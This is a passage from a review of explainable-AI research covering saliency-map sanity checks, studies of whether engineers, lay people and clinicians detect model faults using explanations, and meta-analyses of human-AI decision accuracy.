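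Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied to an early version of these tests in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They printed the sum of the raw scores under each map. Completeness requires that sum to follow the network's output, even if the picture looks unchanged. Adebayo and colleagues accept that their rescaled maps may hide this, but maintain that it doesn't affect how people perceive the pictures. That seems right for an engineer who looks at heatmaps, but not for a program that uses the raw scores.

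Yona and Greenfeld raise a more serious objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). If a photograph contains one centred object, even a random network may respond mostly to that object, in which case the correct maps for the random and trained networks are similar. They therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps had to differ. In one, each image joined two pictures, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop, which had failed the original tests, passed the new ones. In this task, it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both pictures for networks without that training.

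Yona and Greenfeld still agree that nobody should debug a model with maps that don't depend on it. They object that the test's outcome varies with the task, and that on the right task the test may be so easy that it doesn't separate good methods from bad. But I would add that many engineers do work with photographs of single, centred objects, and on those they still can't tell a trained network from a scrambled one by its Guided Backprop map.

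### Planting faults in dog classifiers

A map can depend on the model and still not help anyone find a fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault: misleading backgrounds, wrong training labels, weights reset as if by accident, and test images unlike anything in the training data.

They first examined the maps without users. They pasted every bird onto sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, and the network learned the backgrounds so well that it classified empty scenes with 97 per cent accuracy. The maps emphasised the backgrounds, but they were much less useful for detecting wrong labels, because a training image produced nearly the same map with the wrong label as with the right one.

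Fifty-four people, recruited through a university mailing list, played the role of quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Over 80 per cent had some experience of machine learning. They saw photographs with each model's predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell. The sound model received median ratings of 3 or 4, depending on the type of heatmap. A model trained on random labels received median ratings of 1 or 2, but participants said that they had relied mostly on the predicted breeds, which were plainly wrong.

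The misleading backgrounds tested the maps best because they also appeared in the photographs that participants saw, with every beagle in a canyon and every Great Pyrenees in snow. Median ratings were 2 with gradient maps, 2 with SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, and 3 with integrated gradients. Most participants noticed that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Every participant saw some kind of heatmap, so we can't compare these ratings with ratings made without one.

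Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) later filled that gap in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They included a group without explanations and told only some of the participants that the model might rely on a spurious signal. The planted signals were a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To confirm that a model used the signal, the researchers added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty only if it then assigned more than 85 per cent of those images to the class associated with the signal.

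The study had 200 participants, including 51 machine learning researchers or practitioners. Besides SmoothGrad, it tested TCAV (the concept-based method from the zebra example) and influence functions, which list the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings on the same five-point scale.

| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
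|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model, though people who saw an explanation rated it a point lower than people who saw none. Those who saw influence functions also rated the sound model a point lower, which looks more like general caution than detection. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rated the faulty model below the midpoint. TCAV measures only the concepts someone thinks to test, so an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag won't test for it.

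Neither study reports a detection rate. Someone may give a rating of 2 because they spotted the canyon or because they disliked the heatmap, and a median rating can't be used to tell these cases apart.

The 2022 study also measured the maps themselves on medical images. One model estimated bone age from X-rays of children's hands, and the researchers had put a hospital tag on every image from the pre-puberty group. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for matching the location of the tag and 0.13 to 0.21 for the blurred background. False alarms were also common, because the maps tended to highlight a tag even when the model did not use it.

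*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that some post hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation. The paper makes a fair point about how much information the explanations contain, but an engineer may still miss a difference that the score detects.

### Data scientists who misread their tools

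The trouble extends beyond images. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave eleven data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Six had an additive model from InterpretML, the kind doctors vetted in Münster, and five had SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. The researchers built in six problems that other data scientists had described as common in their work. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average age, 38, which made predicted income jump at exactly that age.

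On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems. Four of the eleven noticed something odd about age 38. Only one noticed that the same employer appeared under three names, "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt". Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, but the researchers had asked them about that directly. The scoring was also generous, since any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as a find. The researchers' questions directed participants to the features concerned, a hint that engineers at work don't get.

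Participants were still confident, rating their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Others trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. Only 5.6 per cent of respondents could accurately say what the scores meant in an explanation of a single prediction, and 1.9 per cent could do so for the global plots.

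Two results are more encouraging. People read the additive model's plots more accurately than the SHAP plots, which supports the case for readable models, though only relative to SHAP. Respondents with more machine learning experience were also more reluctant to deploy the model, although one person with four years of experience saw no warning signs in the rearranged plots.

### Shortcuts found since, and a doubt about the horses

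Recent work mostly confirms the early results on heatmaps, and in one respect its results are worse. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, revisited the horse classifier, the best-known success of saliency maps. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of images. In the first, 80 per cent of the dog photographs but only 20 per cent of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark was a useful shortcut. In the second, half of the photographs of each animal had the watermark, and in the third, none did.

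The networks trained on the first set did use the shortcut. Their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. But five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and the one from the horse study with its original settings, highlighted the watermark for all the networks, even those trained on images without one. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the importance the maps gave to that area, while the watermark's usefulness as a clue in training explained at most 3 per cent.

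So a bright copyright tag was weaker evidence than it seemed, even if the conclusion about the horses was correct. The maps would probably have highlighted the tag in a network that ignored it. To find out whether a network uses the tag, an engineer has to add or remove it and see whether the prediction changes, much as the 2022 study did to confirm its planted faults. Clark and colleagues did not test plain gradient maps, which had done well when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the networks.

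Maps can also miss shortcuts. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that attribution methods may not reveal a model's sensitivity to geometric transformations. This fits the earlier result for blur, since a heatmap can only mark places in an image and neither fault is tied to one place. The paper also notes that larger models and newer training methods have not removed the underlying problem.

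Uninformative explanations may be worse for an engineer than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people learned to predict the decisions of image classifiers, including one that separated huskies from wolves. People who had studied uninformative explanations predicted the decisions less accurately than people who had studied no explanations.

Explanations have exposed shortcuts in some controlled cases. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) worked with sound recordings and knew which ones contained a misleading correlation. Their method explains many predictions for one class, finds the sounds that recur in the explanations, and passes these to a person to check. It revealed that a classifier was using laughter to detect applause. A sound that recurs across hundreds of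 clips is harder for an engineer to dismiss as an oddity than one highlighted in a single heatmap. The evaluation showed that the method surfaces the shortcut, but how often an engineer without prior suspicions would recognise it has not yet been measured.

### Counting the faults that engineers find

The obvious test for engineers is to plant a known fault in a model without telling them, and count how many find it. They should have to name the fault, because they may rate the model poorly for other reasons. Some engineers should receive no explanation, for comparison, and some should receive a sound model, because otherwise an engineer who suspects every model would get a perfect score.

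Researchers have tried parts of this. Kaur and colleagues counted the faults people found but steered them towards the right features. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants read about the wolves in the snow and then marked suspicious concepts in a list to which the researchers had added some likely shortcuts. That measures whether people can recognise a shortcut when they are looking for one, which is easier than discovering it. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) measures a more practical outcome, whether people choose the right repair. Each of its 21 participants worked on four real software faults, two with an automatic diagnosis and two without.

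In the most complete version so far, a language model takes the engineer's place. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some treated an established risk factor as protective, and some made predictions that jumped at an arbitrary value, such as a certain age. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could only submit invented patients and read the predictions, and Liu and Yang asked it to list problems without telling it that they had planted any.

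The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the three kinds of flaw found all 24, so the language model's advantage is that it didn't need to be told what to look for. It was given no saliency maps or feature attributions and experimented directly on the model it was auditing, as an engineer must also do to settle whether a copyright tag matters.

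The false alarms are the weak point. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 per cent failed the check. Most of these existed in the model but were too small to meet the threshold Liu and Yang had set in advance, while 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something that was not there. On average, an audit produced about eleven checkable reports, of which six or seven failed, and an engineer would have to test each report on the model to know which.

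## Lay people using a model's advice to price apartments

Engineers study a model to find its faults. Most other people who see a model's output have a decision to make, and can weigh the prediction along with other information. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 lay people estimated what apartments had sold for with the help of a linear model, which was simple enough to read. The experiments tested whether people used the model's predictions better when they could see how it worked.

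### One model, shown in four ways

In the first experiment, 1,250 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, priced apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. They saw eight features of each apartment, including bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area and distance from the subway. The researchers randomly divided them into five groups of about 250. One group had no model. The other four had a model that used either two features or all eight, and that was either visible, with its coefficients on the screen, or hidden. The visible two-feature model was

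price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The eight-feature model kept these numbers and added terms for the other six features. The two models' predictions were the same for all but one of the test apartments when rounded to the nearest $100,000. The four groups therefore received almost identical advice, so differences between the groups can be attributed to how the researchers presented the model.

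Participants practiced on ten apartments, learning the real price of each, and then worked through twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten of these twelve were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overpriced them because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of how few people might live there. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms and had sold for $649,000, but the model valued it at $1.19 million. The researchers made up the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms.

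### Scoring simulatability

The participants' guesses at the model's output measure simulatability directly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues scored it as

simulation error = |m − uₘ|

where m is the model's prediction and uₘ is the participant's guess at that prediction. They averaged this over the ten ordinary apartments, and lower is better. For a model that answers yes or no, the natural equivalent is the share of answers a person guesses correctly. Either score needs a comparison group, because someone who knows the property market may guess close to the model's output without knowing how the model works.

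The researchers measured how closely people followed the model by the deviation |m − uₐ|, where m is the model's prediction and uₐ is the participant's own estimate of the price. A small deviation is good on the ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than people on average, but bad on the apartments the model overpriced, because it means the participant accepted the mistake.

A person can have a perfect simulation score and still follow the model's errors. For example, two invented participants, Anna and Ben, consider the apartment that sold for $649,000. Anna sees the two-feature formula, calculates 2 × 350,000 + 750 × 1,000 − 260,000 = 1,190,000, and guesses that the model will predict $1.2 million. Ben, who can't see the formula, expects the model to adjust somewhat for the odd layout and guesses $0.9 million. Both then learn that the prediction is $1.2 million and give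 their own estimates of the price.

| | Anna (formula visible) | Ben (formula hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at the model's prediction | $1,200,000 | $900,000 |
| Simulation error | $0 | $300,000 |
| Own estimate of the price | $1,100,000 | $900,000 |
| Deviation from the model | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Error against the real price | $451,000 | $251,000 |

Although Anna understands the model better, she prices the apartment less accurately. She knows exactly how much the formula adds for a second bathroom, but she hasn't asked whether a second bathroom is worth that much in a one-bedroom apartment.

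### What the participants did

The group that saw the two-feature model's formula predicted its output best, by a clear margin. The group that saw all eight coefficients did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. Showing people how the model worked therefore improved simulatability only when the model had two features.

People given the simple visible model were better at simulating its predictions, but they did not follow it more closely when that would have helped. On the ordinary apartments, their estimates were about as far from the model's predictions as those of people given the complex hidden model. They did report slightly more confidence in their model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

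All four groups would have done better by copying the model. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists the average errors from the apartment study as $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model and $200,000 for the model alone. The advice helped people considerably, but they lost part of the benefit by adjusting it.

The third outcome was whether people noticed the model's serious mistakes. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those who could not. On the one with two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model. People who had a model priced that apartment less accurately than those who had none. They relied on the model too much here, though they had relied on it too little when it was roughly right.

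A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, showed the same pattern, so unfamiliarity with Manhattan prices was not the cause.

### Why seeing the formula could hide a mistake

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed the order of events. Participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard of any model, and then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, a standard measure in psychology:

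weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the first estimate and u₂ the revised one. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and moves to $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again there was no significant difference between the simple visible model and the complex hidden one. Telling people that the predictions came from a human expert made no significant difference either. But this time, people who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

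Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explain this by information overload and anchoring. A screen full of coefficients draws attention away from the apartment, so people overlook the odd number of bathrooms. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to stay near a number the person has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their own estimate with their guess at the model's output still on the screen. Those who could simulate the model had guessed a high number, while those who could not, like Ben, had guessed a lower and more sensible one, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the layout. In the third experiment, everyone saw their own first estimate, which they had made without a formula to distract them.

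A pilot for the third experiment suggests that people also learn a formula they can follow. Participants priced each apartment just before seeing the model's prediction for it. In the group with the visible two-feature model, these first estimates were closer to the prediction than in the other groups, probably because people had begun to price apartments at $350,000 a bathroom themselves.

The fourth experiment was designed to separate the two mechanisms. All 800 participants used the two-feature model. They did not guess its output, so they could not anchor on such a guess. People who saw the coefficients were again worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Half of the participants also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw the message departed further from the inflated predictions, and among them, seeing the coefficients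 no longer made a significant difference.

That fits the overload account but doesn't quite prove it, because the message also asked people to allow for the unusual layout. It may therefore have lowered the estimates of people who had noticed the bathrooms but not adjusted for them.

The formula is still worth showing to people who check the model itself. The researchers could design the odd apartments because they had read the formula and seen how much it added for extra bathrooms. Someone inspecting the whole model, as the doctors did with the pneumonia curves, could find the fault the same way. But the coefficients mostly distracted people who were pricing one apartment after another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the coefficients until a user asks for them, having people make their own estimate first, and flagging unusual cases automatically.

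Participants received a flat fee, so they may have been less careful than someone buying a home. This could have raised over-reliance in every group, but it can't easily explain the differences between randomly assigned groups.

### Whether a person and a model do better together

The apartment model was so much more accurate than the participants that their best strategy was to copy it. Bansal and colleagues noticed the same imbalance in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87 per cent of the time. When a model is that much more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more often improves their results, even if they have understood nothing.

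Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and model were about equally accurate, so that each could make up for the other's mistakes. Their studies had 1,626 participants. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, a task on which the model was right 84 per cent of the time. Others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, on which it was right 65 per cent. One group on each task worked alone. Another saw the model's answer and its confidence, and further groups also saw explanations. The explanations were words or phrases highlighted by LIME or by one of the researchers for the reviews, and short written arguments for the logic questions.

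On all three tasks, people with the model did better than either people or the model alone. For beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time alone and 89 per cent when they saw the model's answer and confidence. With LIME's highlights added, they were right 88 per cent of the time. No kind of explanation significantly improved on showing just the answer and confidence in any task. Explanations a researcher picked by hand did no better, so flaws in LIME can't be the only reason the explanations didn't help.

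The averages hid two opposite effects. Explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanation raised their accuracy by about 5 per cent even when the model was wrong, possibly because most people could spot those mistakes unaided.

The researchers also tried showing people the reasons for a second answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with doubtful predictions less often, as intended. But a person who doubts a prediction still has to find the right answer, and overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

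### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, for which 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone (g = −0.23). This second gap was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without, a difference well within the margin of error.

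Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. The combination outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments illustrates this, using the same design and a model that was 73 per cent accurate on each task. People classifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the model. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the model, less than the model's accuracy alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the advice.

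Explanations with an average effect near zero can still change people's decisions. If they help when the model is right and harm when it is wrong, as Bansal and colleagues saw, the two effects can roughly cancel while over-reliance rises.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that in most of them, participants were not told the right answer after each case.

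| Explanations in the re-analysis | Results | g against the better of person and AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback on the right answer | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback on the right answer | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues think that feedback lets people learn when an explanation accompanies a reliable answer. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because only ten of the 74 papers included feedback and none compared results with and without it. In one of those papers, Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer. Their participants beat both baselines with or without explanations, so a positive figure in the second row need not be due to the explanations.

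In *AutoAnalysis*, the newest synthesis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code 1,955 results from 420 papers. They found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. But the analysis covers only generative AI and excludes experiments with simple predictive models, so it doesn't overturn the 2024 result for models like the one that priced apartments. The gain is also measured against people working alone, and people can achieve such a gain by deferring more to an AI that is better than they are. The researchers treat the finding as exploratory because experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in other ways.

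### When explanations do reduce over-reliance

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) provide the best evidence on the other side in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the chance that it is wrong, and accept the answer when checking is too much trouble. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task unaided.

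Five studies with 731 people tested this with mazes. Participants had to identify the real exit among four, and a simulated AI suggested the right one in 80 per cent of cases. Some participants also saw the suggested path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The studies measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

The drawn path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. Tracing a line to see whether it hits a wall is far quicker than solving a maze of that size. Giving the same path in words ("left, up, right") did not reduce over-reliance compared with giving no explanation. When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although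 only 15 people saw that version.

In a study of 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that judging a review was too easy for explanations to save any effort, and that the arguments about the logic questions were too hard to follow. They proposed this after the results were known, and it leaves out another difference between the tasks. In the mazes, a wrong answer always came with a visibly wrong explanation. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote an argument for each wrong option, so even a careful reader could find it convincing.

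The two sets of results agree if an explanation has to meet two conditions. It must look different when the answer is wrong, and seeing the difference must take much less effort than doing the task alone. The person also needs a reason to make that effort. The drawn path met both conditions in large mazes. The apartment formula failed the first, because the arithmetic was correct whether the apartment was overpriced or fairly priced. Anna could verify every step and learn nothing about what buyers pay. The red message gave people a quick clue that this prediction might be wrong, although it didn't explain the model. The model's confidence gives a similar clue, which may be why explanations added so little to it in the experiments of Bansal and colleagues.

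Most explanations of supervised models are more like the formula than the drawn path. A feature attribution can be perfectly faithful to a badly wrong prediction. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as SHAP don't necessarily show users whether a prediction is correct, and that their own study used ideal explanations in a low-stakes game.

Similar past cases may be more useful, because they provide some evidence about the right answer. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites experiments by Chen and co-authors in which non-experts received advice from a model that predicted from tabular data or from one that classified text. Examples were the only kind of explanation that improved their overall performance, while highlighting the important features did not. For the apartment with two bathrooms, examples would be the sale prices of other one-bedroom apartments nearby, which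 a buyer could easily compare with $1.2 million. The apartment experiments did not test whether showing such examples helps.

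## Clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure with AI advice

Unlike the people who priced apartments, clinicians have special knowledge to check a model's advice against, and regulators have relied on that. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The hope is that clinicians who see a bad reason will reject the advice based on it.

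Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The patients had acute respiratory failure, a dangerous loss of lung function. The cause can be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or a combination, and the treatment depends on it.

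### Nine patients and a planted bias

Each clinician worked online through nine vignettes, which are written patient cases with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, they judged how likely each of the three diseases was. They diagnosed the first two patients without help, as a baseline. For the next six, they saw a model's estimates. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps laid over the X-rays as well, and 231 to see only the estimates. The ninth vignette came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

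Three of the six AI-assisted vignettes used a standard model, and the other three used a biased one. The trial's registration, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models. One always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over, another always rated heart failure as highly likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third always rated COPD as highly likely when the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biased models, which gave the standard estimates for the other two diseases.

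Without AI advice, clinicians were right in 73.0 per cent of their judgments (95% interval 68.3 to 77.8). The table shows how much accuracy changed from this baseline.

| AI input | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no heatmap | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
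| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have slightly reduced accuracy, or they may have recovered more than half of the loss caused by the biased models. They did not recover all of it, since accuracy with a biased model and a heatmap was still clearly below the baseline. The benefit of heatmaps with the standard model is just as uncertain, because the two intervals overlap widely.

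The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, reports that the biased models mainly lowered specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. Models that exaggerate the likelihood of disease would be expected to cause such false alarms. Errors may be more common on a ward than in a web survey. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* (2023) quotes a prediction, from an editorial accompanying the study, that time pressure will make this kind of error worse.

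### How a class-activation heatmap works

Heatmaps on medical images usually come from class activation mapping, most often the version called Grad-CAM. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations. Grad-CAM was used 20 times, more than twice as often as any other method.

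An image classifier passes an X-ray through a series of layers. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids called channels, often 7 cells by 7. Roughly speaking, each channel responds to one pattern that the network has learned, and its value Aₖ(i, j) is large if pattern k is present in the part of the image that cell (i, j) covers. The rest of the network turns these values into a score y for a disease, say pneumonia. The method in *Grad-CAM* (2016) first computes how much each pattern matters to that score:

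wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Z is the number of cells, so wₖ is the average rate at which the pneumonia score rises as pattern k gets stronger. The program then adds up the weighted channels in each cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

H(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Finally, it stretches the grid H to the size of the X-ray and colours it. Because of the zeros, a clinician can't see which regions counted against pneumonia.

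A heatmap shows where a model responded but not what it responded to, because each cell's value is a sum over the channels k. For example, in a cell where a rib crosses the lung, one channel might respond to cloudy lung tissue and another to thin bone, each with a value of 3. A sound pneumonia model might give these channels weights of 2 and 0, while a model that is really estimating the patient's age might give them 0 and 2. Both models get 6 for the cell, so it is equally bright in both maps. The maps would differ over the collarbones, where there is bone but little lung. A heatmap can therefore reveal that a model relies on the wrong feature only when that feature is in a different place from the right one, and even then the reader has to work out what that feature is.

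### Why the highlighted bones were a poor warning

Jabbour and colleagues made this as easy as they could. For the pneumonia bias, they trained a model to predict age and presented its output as an estimate of pneumonia. The heatmap for one patient who did not have pneumonia highlighted bones instead of lungs, because bone density is a clue to age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered such explanations obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model. The map was faithful too, since the model really did use the bones. (Grad-CAM was also among the methods whose maps changed when researchers scrambled a network's weights.)

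To benefit from the heatmaps, clinicians had to know what a wrong one would mean. In the maze experiments, anyone could see that a path drawn through a wall was wrong. But a heatmap that highlights the collarbones is a warning only to someone who knows that a model can score well by using a clue unrelated to the disease. According to AuntMinnie, 66.7 per cent of the participants were not aware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. A clinician who is unaware of this may think the highlighted bones are a quirk of how the heatmap was drawn, or that the model has detected something there that people miss.

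Clinicians who distrusted the map still had to make the diagnosis themselves, and more than a quarter of their unaided judgments had been wrong. They had also seen a high number for pneumonia. The apartment experiments suggest that people find it hard to adjust their estimates away from such a number, though Jabbour and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The participants were clinicians who treated patients, not radiologists, which the researchers count as a limitation. Radiologists also follow wrong advice, though they might have done better. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced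 ones. Ud Din and colleagues cite a larger experiment, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, that added explanations. Heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect suggestions, with or without numerical attributes. Ud Din and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe.

### Agreement with what radiologists mark

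A heatmap that highlights bone would be a better warning of a faulty model if the heatmaps of sound models reliably highlighted the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) checked this by comparing heatmaps from seven saliency methods with regions that radiologists had outlined. One common score for such comparisons is intersection over union, the area in both regions divided by the area in either. If the outline and the highlighted region each cover 100 square centimetres and share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33.

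Grad-CAM generally came closest to the outlines, but all seven methods did significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists who marked the same images. Grad-CAM's gap with the radiologists was widest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes. A clinician who sees a heatmap miss the disease therefore can't conclude that the model is faulty, because heatmaps from good models also miss disease.

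Radiologists' gaze is a weaker standard for judging saliency maps than the regions they outline. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021), gaze patterns on chest X-rays correlated at 0.63 between radiologists and at 0.44 with the best Grad-CAM maps. But radiologists look at much the same areas of every chest X-ray. After a correction for this, agreement between radiologists was only 0.03, so a map could score well on the uncorrected measure by highlighting the middle of every image.

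All these scores measure plausibility, meaning how reasonable an explanation looks to an expert. They don't measure faithfulness, because the comparison doesn't depend on how the model reached its output. The age model's heatmap would score very low against a radiologist's outline of pneumonia, even though it was faithful to the model. A method that highlighted the lungs regardless of what the model did would score well but be useless for finding faults. *Mask of Truth* (2025) warns that medical image models rely on irrelevant parts of images, which inflates their test results. A hospital that chooses the method with the most plausible heatmaps may therefore choose the one that best hides this reliance.

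A low score is ambiguous for the same reason. Either the map shows the wrong location for what the model used, or the model used something a radiologist wouldn't.

### Validation or reasons

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam conclude that doctors should not rely on such explanations for individual patients. They think current methods are unlikely to provide the benefits supporters hope for at the bedside, whether clinicians' trust, transparent decisions or less bias. This is partly because a clinician has to guess what the model found in a bright region of a heat map and will tend to guess something sensible. They would rather have developers validate models thoroughly, on patients from both their own and other hospitals. Doctors often use drugs on this basis, since a trial can show that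 a drug works before anyone knows how.

Babic and co-authors made a related complaint in *Science*. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, they argue that post hoc explanations give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding a model better.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) replies that critics of explainable AI have valid concerns, but that validation alone can't keep clinicians in control of AI systems. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and treated a visit from a priest as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. This works in the hospital that supplied the data, so validation there would confirm it. If visiting customs change, the predictions may go wrong, and a doctor who knows that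 the model relies on the priest's visit can explain why a prediction should be ignored. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) opens with a similar case, a pneumonia model that counted asthma as protective.

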